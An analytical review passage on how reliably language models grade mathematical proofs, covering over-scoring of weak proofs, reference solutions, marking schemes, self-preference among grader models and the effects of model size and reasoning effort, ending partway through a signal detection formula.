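### Weak proofs graded without a reference

Much of the evidence comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Its dataset, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for 145 problems from six competitions. Experts graded them from 0 to 7, using marking schemes drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro but giving credit for other valid methods. The researchers compared o3's grading when it was given only the problem and the proof with its grading when it was also given a reference solution and the marking scheme.

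On weak proofs, worth 0 to 2 points, the researchers found that o3 without these aids over-scored by 1.7 points on average. This figure seems to be the gap between the two versions of the grader, not between the grader and the experts. In a smaller test, the researchers compared o3's grades with expert grades on proofs of 36 problems by two small models. Its grades were off by 1.76 points on average without aids and by 0.49 with both. About 70% of the proofs earned 0 and so couldn't be scored too low, which means most of the error without aids was probably over-scoring.

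Polish is only one possible explanation. A grader that can't tell how good a proof is may settle on a middling score, which is too high for weak proofs and too low for strong ones. The ProofBench results fit this pattern, because on proofs worth 5 to 7 points the grader without aids gave scores 0.8 points lower than the one with them. The ProofBench researchers think that without a reference o3 struggles to judge how far an incomplete proof has progressed, which resembles Mahdavi and colleagues' account of partial credit. In support, they report that o3 over-scored by 1.4 points on problems for which its own proofs had earned 2 points or less. But those problems were probably also hard for the other models that wrote proofs, so this may be the same over-scoring of weak proofs counted a second time.

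The researchers also inspected the 20 proofs on which the two versions of o3 disagreed most, by at least 4 points, and found that 16 combined sophisticated presentation with fundamental logical errors. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because there is no comparison group. The three author models each earned 6 or more points on fewer than 30% of the problems, and all of them write fluently whether or not their proofs are correct. If most flawed proofs in ProofBench look polished, most of those that cause large disagreements will look polished too. A useful comparison would be with flawed proofs of similar quality on which both versions of the grader agreed.

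### The Putnam 2022 B5 proof

One of the 20 proofs was o3's solution to problem B5 of the 2022 Putnam contest. The problem concerns sums a₁X₁ + … + aₙXₙ, where the aᵢ are integers and each Xᵢ independently equals 1 with probability p, −1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise. It asks for which values of p the sum is at least as likely to be 0 as any other number, whatever the integers are. The answer is p ≤ 1/4.

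With the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 gave the proof 1 point and objected that its "log-concavity inequality fails when |aᵢ| > 1". Without them, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points.

A list of probabilities is log-concave if the square of each one is at least the product of its two neighbours. A symmetric log-concave list without gaps peaks in the middle, and adding independent variables preserves the property, so it is a natural tool for this problem. It works when every aᵢ is 1 and p ≤ 1/3. But it fails for 2X₁, which can only be −2, 0 or 2, because the value 1 has probability 0 while its neighbours 0 and 2 have positive probabilities.

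The failure affects the result as well as the method. For p = 0.3, which is below 1/3, the sum X₁ + 2X₂ is 0 only if both variables are 0, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The sum is 1 if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, or if X₁ = −1 and X₂ = 1, which has probability 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21. So 1 is more likely than 0, and a proof that relies on log-concavity for all integers can't be repaired with a line of explanation.

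The mathematics therefore supports the grade of 1, although the researchers don't give the experts' score. It is less clear why the other version of the grader awarded 7. Fluent writing may have misled it, but o3 had also written the proof and may have failed to detect its own mistake. The version with aids also had the correct range of p from the reference solution, so if the proof ended with a different range, comparing the two would have been enough to indicate an error.

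### Mistakes that remain with a marking scheme

ProofGrader, the study's best grader, always receives a reference solution and a marking scheme, yet it sometimes gave credit that looks like credit for resemblance. The researchers read 50 badly graded solutions, and in some of them the sections, lemmas and final condition matched the marking scheme although the central claim was false. In its solution to the second problem of the 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad, o3 made several correct manipulations but then restated a key condition wrongly, which led it to claim that a whole range of values always met the condition when they did not. This is the closest published example of outline credit.

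ProofGrader also over-scored some solutions that used an impressive technique without showing that it applied. For a 2023 problem from the same contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a "height function" but never verified that the paths in its construction do not cross or that the resulting order is consistent, two facts the proof needed. The researchers conclude that the technical vocabulary led ProofGrader to give the solution too high a score. It may equally have missed an ordinary justification gap, as graders also do in plainly written proofs. Nobody rewrote the solution in simpler language and graded it again to test this, and the researchers don't report how many of the 50 solutions fit each description.

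Untidy proofs sometimes lost points they deserved. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with false equations, then started again and reached a valid proof. Human markers graded the final argument, while ProofGrader also counted the false start and gave almost no points. In another DeepSeek-R1 solution, a single error lost points under several items in the marking scheme and also led to a general deduction. o3's solution to a 2023 USA Mathematical Olympiad geometry problem used a valid coordinate approach but mislabelled one point, and ProofGrader treated every later statement about angles and collinearity as unjustified.

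These cases suggest that messy writing can lower a score, but none of them is a penalty for the route a solution takes. The coordinate solution comes closest, but ProofGrader's criticism concerned the label and its consequences, not the use of coordinates.

### Dense mathematical typesetting

A proof full of symbols and displayed equations can look rigorous even if its logic is broken. Gonzalez and colleagues looked for an effect of presentation on scores across all of QEDBench by comparing how densely each proof used LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematical formulas, with the scores the graders gave it. The correlation between density and score was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

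The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in scores that a straight-line relationship accounts for, which is 2.9% for Qwen 2.5 Max, 2.5% for Llama 4 Maverick and about 0.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. With more than 1,300 proofs, the two positive correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small. Typesetting can therefore explain only a little of Llama 4 Maverick's leniency. Llama 4 Maverick gives high scores to almost everything, which may also hide part of the effect, since a correlation can't be large when the scores barely vary.

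Even the small correlations may not mean that the graders rewarded typesetting. Gonzalez and colleagues interpret them as credit unrelated to correctness, but their correlations don't adjust for the experts' scores. Proofs about differential equations probably contain more formulas than proofs in combinatorics, and the models that wrote the proofs also did much better in that field. Formula density could therefore correlate with high scores simply because those proofs were better.

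GPT-5.2 Pro's result makes it less likely that denser proofs really were better. Its scores followed the experts' more closely than any other grader's, so if that were the explanation, its scores should have risen with density too. The correlation between density and the experts' own scores would answer the question, and Gonzalez and colleagues have the data to calculate it.

Some evidence suggests that presentation also affects grading outside proofs. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive sentences to otherwise identical wrong solutions, and average scores rose by up to 8%. But they used older models and left out proof questions.

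### Does a reference help or mislead?

A reference solution could help the grader find the failed step in a copied proof by showing what a correct proof does at that point. But the grader could also use the reference as a checklist of familiar features, most of which the copied proof has.

The Open Proof Corpus tests whether showing graders the official solution changes their accuracy. Dekoninck and colleagues worried that graders might have seen the official solutions during training, and wanted to measure the largest advantage this could give. They showed eight graders the official solution along with each of the 292 test proofs. The changes in accuracy ranged from a drop of 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 8 more wrong verdicts) to a gain of 4.7 points for R1-Qwen3-8B, a small open model (about 14 fewer). Four graders improved, four got worse, and the average gain was 1 point. Dekoninck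 and colleagues call the changes small and non-significant.

ProofBench's results are more favourable to references. The table shows the average difference between the grader's score and the experts', in points out of 7, for five graders that both studies tested. The last column gives the change in pass/fail accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus.

| Grader | No aids | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both | Accuracy change with official solution |
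|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 | +2.8 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 | −0.1 |

On ProofBench, a reference alone reduced over-scoring for every grader, although by only 0.13 points for DeepSeek-R1. In both studies, the reference helped o3 and o4-mini most and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1.

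The grading scales explain much of the remaining disagreement, since a reference can correct a lot of undeserved partial credit without changing any pass/fail verdicts. Accuracy would also stay the same if a reference stopped a grader from passing ten flawed proofs but made it fail ten correct ones that used unfamiliar methods. Dekoninck and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately, so their test can't rule out that they offset each other.

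The ProofBench results give one hint that reference solutions lead graders to award undeserved credit. Every grader in the table gave higher scores on average, by 0.31 to 0.47 points, when it had a reference solution as well as the marking scheme. Graders that rewarded overlap with the reference would produce this result.

However, the instructions also changed. With the marking scheme alone, the grader had to follow it exactly. With both aids, the standard prompt made the scheme advisory and told the grader to give equivalent credit for valid alternative steps. When the researchers ran o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro with both aids under strict instructions, their average scores were only 0.08, 0.09 and 0.17 points higher than with the marking scheme alone, so most of the increase came from the more flexible instructions.

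On this evidence, giving a grader a reference solution removes more undeserved credit than it creates. Averages can't show whether this holds for flawed proofs that closely follow the reference, which are the ones that could get credit for their outline alone.

### Marking schemes and unfamiliar routes

A marking scheme can directly cause outline credit, because it attaches points to each stage of a solution. The experts who reviewed draft schemes for ProofBench complained mainly that many gave points for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula. Such a scheme for the prime problem might award a point for forming a number N from the list, and the copied proof would earn it. The final prompt for drafting schemes requires a list of items that earn no points, and the experts judged about 85% of the finished schemes reasonable and of high quality.

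A scheme helps partly because it shows how the experts divided the points. When the researchers replaced the original schemes with new ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3, the share of o3's grades within one point of the experts' fell from 76.5% to about 70%. The new schemes may have been worse, but even an equally good one could divide partial credit differently. Better error detection therefore does not explain all of the reduction in over-scoring in the table.

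The experts also noticed that the draft schemes usually followed the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the human marking scheme gave partial credit based on how strong a bound the student proved, while the drafts gave it for steps in the official argument. A student who proved a weaker bound by another method would earn points under the human scheme but might earn none under the draft.

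Even a scheme that allows several methods can leave out a valid one. A combinatorics problem in QEDBench concerns descents in permutations, which are places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The human experts' scheme lists two acceptable methods, pairing off permutations so that they cancel and using generating functions. A second scheme, written for a particular course, also accepts a proof by recurrence. A grader that followed the first scheme literally would have no entry for a recurrence proof, although the method is valid.

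Gonzalez and colleagues told their experts to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its route, but they suspect that the model graders were less flexible. They attribute DeepSeek-V3's false rejections to a failure to generalise beyond standard templates, and suggest that Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 probably penalised valid algorithms written in an unusual form. Neither explanation has been tested. A useful test would compare the false rejection rates of correct proofs that follow a route in the marking scheme and correct proofs that do not.

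Such a test would also depend on the human labels. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have undervalued some valid non-standard proofs. If an expert and a grader both wrongly fail such a proof, this counts as agreement in the study.

ProofAutoGrader provides more direct evidence, as it marked down some correct but unconventional solutions. Its evaluation doesn't measure how much more often this happened than with conventional solutions, so we know these penalties occur but not how common they are.

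### Isolating the effect of resemblance

The evidence for outline credit is indirect, consisting mainly of the researchers' interpretation of a few ProofGrader outputs. No experiment described here holds a flaw constant while changing how closely the proof resembles a known solution. The evidence for presentation credit is slightly better, because the typesetting correlations cover many proofs and the persuasion experiment changed only the wording. But the correlations are small, and the experiment did not involve proofs.

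Ospanov and colleagues came close to testing this when they inserted errors into correct solutions. Their flawed proofs keep most of a known outline, but there is no matching set of equally flawed proofs that lack one. Such a set would be difficult to create, because changing the argument also changes the flaw, which may then be easier or harder to spot.

Changing the reference and leaving the proof alone avoids this problem. A researcher could have the same grader judge the copied prime proof twice, once with the standard solution, which also starts from a list and builds a number N, and once with the solution from powers of 2. Both references are correct. If the copied proof reliably scores higher with the standard solution, credit for the matching outline is the likely reason, although one reference might also make the error easier to see. Repeating the comparison across many problems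 and varying the roles of the two references would reduce that risk.

The same exchange would measure any penalty for taking a different route. The valid proof from powers of 2 should receive full marks with either reference, so a lower score with the standard solution would be such a penalty. ProofBench would be a good starting point because it collected all the human-written solutions that could be found for each problem.

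Testing for presentation credit requires the opposite design, with a fixed reference and several versions of one flawed proof. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the paper on the MathArena platform, includes a prompt for this kind of rewriting, which the next section covers. The rewriting must preserve the mistake, because a model that polishes the copied prime proof might detect that 21 = 3 × 7 and correct the argument, and the grader would then be right to score the polished version higher.

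## Preference for proofs by the same model or model family

In several of the evaluations above, the grading models also write some of the proofs or share a developer with models that do. If such a grader gives extra points to proofs by its own model or developer, collecting more proofs doesn't remove the bias. *Beyond Benchmarks* points out that a noisy measure still ranks models correctly on average if it is unbiased and better than guessing. A biased measure can rank them in the wrong order even when it is accurate for each model.

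### What remains after quality and severity

A grader's score for a proof has four parts:

score = proof quality + grader severity + same-family term + noise.

Severity here is positive for a generous grader and negative for a strict one, and it applies to every author. The same-family term is called *self-preference* when the grader and the author are the same model, and *family preference* when they are different models from the same developer or model line.

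Suppose experts give model A's proofs an average of 5 points out of 7 and model B's proofs 3. Model A, acting as grader, gives its own proofs an average of 6.5 and B's 4. It over-scores its own proofs by 1.5 points and B's by 1, so its self-preference is 0.5 points. This calculation assumes that A would also over-score an unrelated model's proofs by 1 point if they were as good as its own. The assumption can fail because graders often over-score weak proofs more than strong ones.

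A grader may also overrate its own proofs because it repeats the mistakes it made when writing them. Suppose the task is to show that if a function f on the real numbers satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) and f(xy) = f(x)f(y) for all x and y, then either f(x) = 0 for all x or f(x) = x for all x. A model argues that the first equation forces f(x) = cx and that the second then gives c = c², so c is 0 or 1.

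The conclusion is true, but the first equation alone doesn't imply f(x) = cx, because some discontinuous functions also satisfy it. The proof has to use the second equation earlier to show that f(t²) = f(t)² ≥ 0, so f never decreases. Any non-decreasing function that satisfies the first equation has the form cx. A model that wrongly treats the first equation as enough will write the faulty proof and later approve it. In a *shared error* like this, the grader repeats the author model's mistake because their reasoning is similar.

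Severity, shared error and self-preference can all make a grader pass this proof when it is the author. They differ in what happens when the same grader marks other proofs of the same quality:

| Cause | Same faulty argument in another model's words | Another model's proof with a different, equally serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Over-scored | Over-scored |
| Shared error | Over-scored | Scored correctly |
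| Self-preference | Scored correctly | Scored correctly |

A study that compares only a grader's average scores for different authors can't separate the last two causes. The model that makes a certain mistake most often is usually also the one that misses it when grading, so shared errors also raise a grader's scores for its own proofs more than for other authors' proofs.

A model's ability to recognise its own text is separate from any preference for that text. A model that recognises its own text might favour it, treat it the same as any other or mark it more harshly. A model can also favour its own text without recognising it, for instance because it gives higher marks to arguments laid out the way it lays out its own.

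### Less accurate on their own proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues had four of the models that wrote proofs for the Open Proof Corpus grade one another's work and their own. The table shows the percentage of each grader's verdicts that matched the human label.

| Author of the proofs | Gemini 2.5 Pro grading | o4-mini grading | o3 grading | Qwen3-235B grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 80.0 |
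| o4-mini | 87.1 | 81.3 | 84.8 | 81.9 |
| o3 | 91.6 | 83.1 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.6 | 84.1 | 87.8 | 84.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were each least accurate when grading their own proofs, while Qwen3-235B was most accurate on its own. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes.

Some graders are better than others, and some authors' proofs are harder to judge, so the raw figures need adjusting. The usual method is to subtract the author's average (its row) and the grader's average (its column) from each figure and add back the average of the whole table, which the two subtractions have removed twice. For Gemini 2.5 Pro grading itself, this gives

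79.4 − 83.05 − 84.68 + 83.43 = −4.9.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was 4.9 points less accurate at grading its own proofs than its general accuracy and the difficulty of those proofs would predict. By the same calculation, o4-mini was 2.9 points less accurate than predicted, o3 was 6.2 points less accurate, and Qwen3-235B was 2.3 points more accurate.

The pattern is less striking once the other twelve figures are adjusted in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on Qwen3-235B's proofs is −4.9, the same as on its own. The largest deviation in the table is +7.7, for Gemini 2.5 Pro grading o3. OpenAI made both o3 and o4-mini, but their results on each other's proofs are close to zero (0.0 when o4-mini grades o3 and +0.6 the other way round). The table therefore shows no sign of a family effect on accuracy.

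The sample is also small. Dekoninck and colleagues give margins of error between 3.4 and 5.2 points, which would be right for about 250 independent verdicts per figure, but the whole test set contained only 292 proofs. All sixteen percentages exactly match what we would see if every grader marked each proof five times, with 62 proofs by o4-mini and 64 by each of the other three models. If so, the margins treat repeated verdicts on one proof as independent, although a model usually gives the same verdict again, and the true margins could be close to 10 points. The four adjusted results would then correspond to about three proofs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two for o4-mini, four for o3 and one or two for Qwen3-235B.

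Three of the four graders did worst on their own proofs. If each grader's worst result fell on one of the four authors at random, the chance of at least three graders doing so would be 13/256, or about 5%. This suggests that graders may do worse on their own proofs, but the fourth grader did best on its own, so a general rule is hard to defend.

### Lower accuracy is not favour

Accuracy does not separate false acceptances from false rejections, so even a reliable drop in accuracy would not show that a grader favours itself. On the reading above, o3 gave about 74 wrong verdicts out of 320 on its own proofs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 27 on the same proofs. o3 would have passed its own proofs 23 percentage points too often if all 74 were false acceptances, or 23 points too rarely if all were false rejections. Dekoninck and colleagues report only the total. Qwen3-235B could likewise have favoured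 itself while grading its own proofs more accurately than others'.

The adjustment can also create a deficit where there is no special relationship at all. Consider two imaginary graders whose error rates are the same for every author. The lenient one passes 95% of correct proofs and 40% of flawed ones. The strict one passes 75% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones. They mark proofs by two authors, and their accuracy is:

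| Grader | Author X (60% of proofs correct) | Author Y (20% of proofs correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 81% | 67% |
| Strict | 81% | 87% |

For the lenient grader and author Y, the adjusted result is 67 − 77 − 74 + 79 = −5, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on its own proofs. The lenient grader is equally likely to miss a mistake by either author, but author Y makes more mistakes. If the grader were author Y, it would therefore seem especially likely to miss its own mistakes. Separate false acceptance and false rejection rates for each pair of models would remove this problem, and the public proofs and labels of the Open Proof Corpus make it possible to measure them.

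The human labels may also hide some shared errors. If o4-mini wrote a proof with a mistake it can't detect, its summary of possible problems for the human judges would omit the mistake, and a judge who relied on the summary would be more likely to miss it. The proof would then be labeled "correct", and o4-mini's later approval would count as accurate. Dekoninck and colleagues found that o4-mini's overall agreement with the judges did not change after the judges began receiving the summaries, but that check did not look at o4-mini's own proofs separately. They withheld the summaries in the experiment where o4-mini chose among its own attempts, to avoid this kind of compounding bias. Of the three graders with a deficit, o4-mini has the smallest, as this explanation would predict, but the gap between it and Gemini 2.5 Pro is only about one proof.

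### A regression on university-level proofs

Gonzalez and colleagues estimated the same-family term directly from the QEDBench scores. They fitted a regression, a formula whose constants a computer chooses to match the data as closely as possible. In words, it is

grader's score = β × expert score + grader's constant + γ (only if same family) + proof's constant + noise.

The expert score represents the proof's quality, and the grader's constant represents the grader's severity. The proof's constant absorbs anything about a proof that shifts all seven graders' scores in the same direction. For example, if a neat layout raised every grader's score by 0.1, the proof's constant would account for it and γ would not change. The coefficient γ therefore measures how much a grader's score for proofs by its own model or family exceeds the score expected from its severity, the expert score and the other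 graders' scores.

Gonzalez and colleagues report γ for four families. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the reported one if the true effect were zero.

| Family | Grader | Author models | Same-family term | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.033 | below 0.0001 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.002 | 0.65 |
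| GPT | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 Pro, presumably with o3-deep-research | −0.009 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | −0.014 | 0.009 |

They call these effects negligible, which seems right for three families. A deduction of 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1 is about a tenth of a point out of 7. It is statistically detectable because the data contain thousands of scores, but it is too small to matter, and it goes against the grader's own family.

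The result for Gemini is harder to dismiss. Gemini 3 Pro, listed under slightly different spellings, appears to be the only model in the study that both wrote and graded proofs. Its row, which has the only positive estimate, is therefore the only one that measures self-preference, while the other three measure family preference.

An average effect of 0.033 is small, about a quarter of a point out of 7, but experts had already given Gemini's proofs an average of 0.91, which left at most 0.09 to add. The effect may also have been concentrated in the 13.6% of Gemini's proofs that experts failed. If it all came from those, each would have gained about 0.24 on average, enough to lift a score from 0.75 to 1. Nothing in the published results shows that this happened. But a shared error would produce this pattern, since a grader can repeat a mistake only in a proof that contains one, and a single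 average would make the effect look harmless. A regression on the failed proofs alone, with its own same-family term, would show whether the effect is larger there.

The regression also can't detect every advantage a family might have. Gonzalez and colleagues considered whether marking schemes drafted by GPT-5.2 Pro might favour GPT models, and they answer that the experts revised the drafts and that the regression found almost no same-family effect. The first reply is better, because a scheme built around how GPT models solve a problem would raise all seven graders' scores for GPT proofs, and the regression would attribute that increase to the proofs themselves. The experts used the same schemes, so their scores for GPT proofs might rise too.

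### Three models mark the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The clearest case of models raising their own scores comes from MathArena, a platform that tests models on new competitions. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports how GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 graded solutions to the six problems of the March 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, including their own. Each model attempted each problem four times, and each attempt was worth up to 7 points, so the maximum score was 168. The table converts the published percentages into points, with each grader's difference from the final human grade in brackets.

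| Author of the proofs | Human grade | Gemini 3.1 Pro grading | Claude Opus 4.6 grading | GPT-5.4 grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 160 | 160 (0) | 161 (+1) | 161 (+1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 125 | 144 (+19) | 135 (+10) | 125 (0) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 111 (+32) | 99 (+20) | 79 (0) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro raised its own score by 11.3 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 raised its own by 11.9, and GPT-5.4 raised its own by 0.6, or one point out of 168. But Gemini 3.1 Pro raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by even more, 19 percentage points. Reporting only the scores that graders gave themselves would therefore make general leniency look like self-preference.

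As a share of the points that human graders deducted, Claude Opus 4.6 shows no self-preference and Gemini 3.1 Pro shows a little. Claude Opus 4.6 restored 22% of the deducted points to its own proofs and 23% to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. It added twice as many points to its own proofs, but those proofs had also lost about twice as many (89, against 43 for Gemini's). Gemini 3.1 Pro restored 44% to its own proofs and 36% to Claude Opus 4.6's, a difference that amounts to three or four points over 24 proofs.

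The additive formula gives a very different result here. Subtracting row and column averages, as for the Open Proof Corpus, gives a same-family term of 0.9 percentage points each for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and 5.5 for GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 gave itself only one point too many. The formula assumes that generous graders are as generous to GPT-5.4 as to everyone else, but they could not be, because its proofs had lost only 8 points. This makes GPT-5.4's ordinary score for itself look like favouritism. When one author's proofs are nearly perfect, it is more sensible to compare shares of lost points, although 8 lost points give almost no information about GPT-5.4 as an author.

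The models' order stayed the same under all three graders, with GPT-5.4 first and Claude Opus 4.6 last. But under Gemini 3.1 Pro's grading, GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrank from 21 percentage points to 9.5. If models were closer in score, the same leniency could change their ranking, even without self-preference.

The human grades in this comparison depended partly on the model graders. The reviewers checked every solution, but they could read the three models' explanations to work faster. For the two geometry problems out of six, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the models had together found every relevant flaw, and mainly checked that similar flaws received similar deductions. A mistake that all three models missed in those proofs would have gone unpenalized in the human grade as well. The comparison is therefore good at showing that one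 grader was more lenient than another, but it can't reveal an error common to all three. It may also make GPT-5.4 look more accurate than it is, because the reviewers whose grades it closely matched had read its objections.

### Hiding the author

As a precaution, proof studies commonly remove the author's name before grading. The prompt in QEDBench presents every text to the grader as a "student solution". *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a post by the AI coding tool company Cline, describes how GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded proofs from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without knowing which model had written them. The eight contestants included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, one from each grader's family. Comparing the two graders' scores for these two contestants could test for family preference, but with six proofs per contestant, only a very large effect would be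 noticeable.

Hiding the author's name stops a grader from favouring a proof because of that name, but the style can still reveal who wrote it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that MathArena's human reviewers noticed clear differences in style between models. They found GPT-5.4's proofs precise and well organised into claims and lemmas, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's were more explanatory and walked through the intermediate steps. Qwen3.5-397B often left out important details, and GLM 5 wrote long paragraphs that were hard to follow. A model grader might notice these differences too.

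The MathArena team therefore had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite every proof before grading, with instructions to keep the mathematical content, remove redundancies such as a restatement of the problem, and use formal mathematical language with correct typesetting. The team checked by hand that the model followed these instructions reliably. Rewriting makes a preference for one author's layout less likely to explain the scores in the table. It can't remove a shared error, because the rewritten proof must keep the original argument and its mistakes.

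The rewriting may also introduce a preference of its own, because every proof now has Gemini's wording. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites a 2024 paper by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which links self-preference to familiarity in work outside mathematics. It found that models over-score text that is predictable to them, whether or not they wrote it. If the same holds for proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would be generous to all the rewritten ones. It was the most lenient of the three graders, with 51 points too many across all three authors, against 31 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 for GPT-5.4. But it may have been just as lenient with the original texts, and checking that would require a separate round of grading.

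Dekoninck and colleagues took their interest in self-evaluation from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which studied summaries of news articles. It found that the better a model became at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This preference should have less influence on a careful grader of proofs, because judging summaries leaves a lot of room for taste, while a proof that claims every additive function is linear is wrong in any style.

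A researcher could test whether the named author affects a grader's scores by giving it the same flawed proof three times, once with no author named, once labelled as the grader's own earlier work, and once labelled as another model's. Since the text is identical, any consistent difference in score would come from the label. Swapping the labels, so that the grader's real work appears as a competitor's, would also show whether the label or the text has more influence. These tests measure the effect of being told who the author is, so to measure recognition the researcher would have to ask the grader to pick out its own proofs from a set on the same problems. None of the three proof studies reports a label test or a recognition test.

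### Favour, recognition or shared error

The evidence for outright favour is weak. The Open Proof Corpus measured accuracy, which doesn't show whether the errors were lenient or harsh. In QEDBench, three of the four model families have an effect of zero or slightly below. In MathArena's olympiad grading, Claude Opus 4.6's apparent leniency toward its own proofs disappears once the comparison accounts for the number of lost points. Only Gemini shows a positive effect in both of these later studies, at about a quarter of a point out of 7 in QEDBench and roughly 0.15 points per proof at the olympiad. These two small effects, found in two versions of Gemini, justify more tests of Gemini graders on Gemini proofs, but they don't establish self-preference in language models generally.

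No one has tested whether graders recognize proofs by their own model or model family, and a grader that never identified an author could have produced every figure in the three tables.

Shared errors are the most plausible cause of the deficits in the Open Proof Corpus. They would make a grader less accurate on its own proofs even without a bias towards them, and they could also explain Gemini's small surplus in QEDBench. The flawed Putnam proof that o3 wrote and then passed may be an example, but it is only one proof, and o3 might have missed the same error in another author's work. Nobody has yet tested whether a model misses a mistake from its own proofs when that mistake is put into another author's proof.

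Models from different families can also make the same errors. All five author models in QEDBench left connectedness out of the graph problem, and nearly all the graders approved proofs of the false algebra statement. When models from every developer make the same mistake, a same-family term is zero by construction, because graders from the author model's family are no more likely to miss the flaw than other graders. Estimated family preference can therefore be low even when shared errors are common. Choosing a grader from another developer would guard against family preference, but not against mistakes that both developers' models make.

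## Which errors shrink with stronger models and longer reasoning

A stronger grader might catch mistakes that models from several developers share, but a grader can become stronger in several ways. A developer can release a larger or newer model, or train a model to reason at length before it answers. Users can turn reasoning off in some of these models, or raise a model's *reasoning effort*, which lets it reason at greater length before its verdict. Comparisons often change several of these at once. GPT-5, for example, is newer than GPT-4o and also reasons before it answers, so a difference between their grades doesn't show which change mattered.

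### Frontier and smaller models on the same proofs

In April 2026, Naik and colleagues compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open-weight models: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion. All six graded olympiad proofs from three datasets under three prompts, without a reference solution or marking scheme.

Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The frontier models led the smaller models by about 6 or 7 points on average, almost entirely because they accepted fewer flawed proofs. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average, while the two groups' false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points.

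Reasoning effort may explain part of that lead. Naik and colleagues ran the frontier models at low and high effort but did not use high effort for the open models in the main comparison. High effort raised the open models' balanced accuracy on a subset of 400 proofs. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3 points, more than twice the gap between the best and worst models.

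*Judging What We Cannot Solve* tests the effect of size more cleanly by comparing a smaller and a larger model from the same line. Its graders scored model-written solutions to research-level problems from 1 to 10, and each grader scored every solution 64 times. Each problem had four correct and five wrong solutions. The chance that a correct solution outscored a wrong one, which would be 50% with guessing, was 65.8% for Qwen3-30B and 69.5% for Qwen3-235B. For GPT-OSS it was 69.0% with 20 billion parameters and 71.4% with 120 billion. Using six to eight times as many parameters therefore raised the figure by only two to four points.

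The larger Qwen model was also overconfident. It scored 90% of the correct model-written solutions above its own average for the problem, but also 53% of the wrong ones. Overall, about 69% of the nine solutions scored above average, which can happen only if a few low scores pull the average down. Six scores of 10 and three of 4, for example, average 8. This suggests that scores cluster near the top of the scale, where they do little to separate correct solutions from wrong ones. Qwen3-30B also scored 53% of the wrong solutions above average, so the larger model showed no improvement on this measure.

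The Open Proof Corpus shows a larger gain between generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B averaged between 81% and 85% accuracy in the test where they also graded their own proofs, while the later GPT-5 reached 89.3% in a single pass. Dekoninck and colleagues report a headline accuracy of 90.8% for GPT-5, but they also trained an open model with only 8 billion parameters on the corpus, and it reached 88.1%. On the 292 test proofs, that is about eight more wrong verdicts than GPT-5's headline result.

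### Stricter, or better at telling proofs apart

A grader can pass fewer flawed proofs without getting any better at recognising them, simply by failing more proofs of every kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, offers a way to separate strictness from skill. Suppose that a grader forms some degree of suspicion about each proof and fails the proof when the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows one bell curve for correct proofs and another of equal width, further up the scale, for flawed ones, then the distance between the peaks measures how well the grader tells the two apart. In standard deviations, that distance is

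d′ = z(share of correct proofs passed) + z(share of flawed proofs failed),

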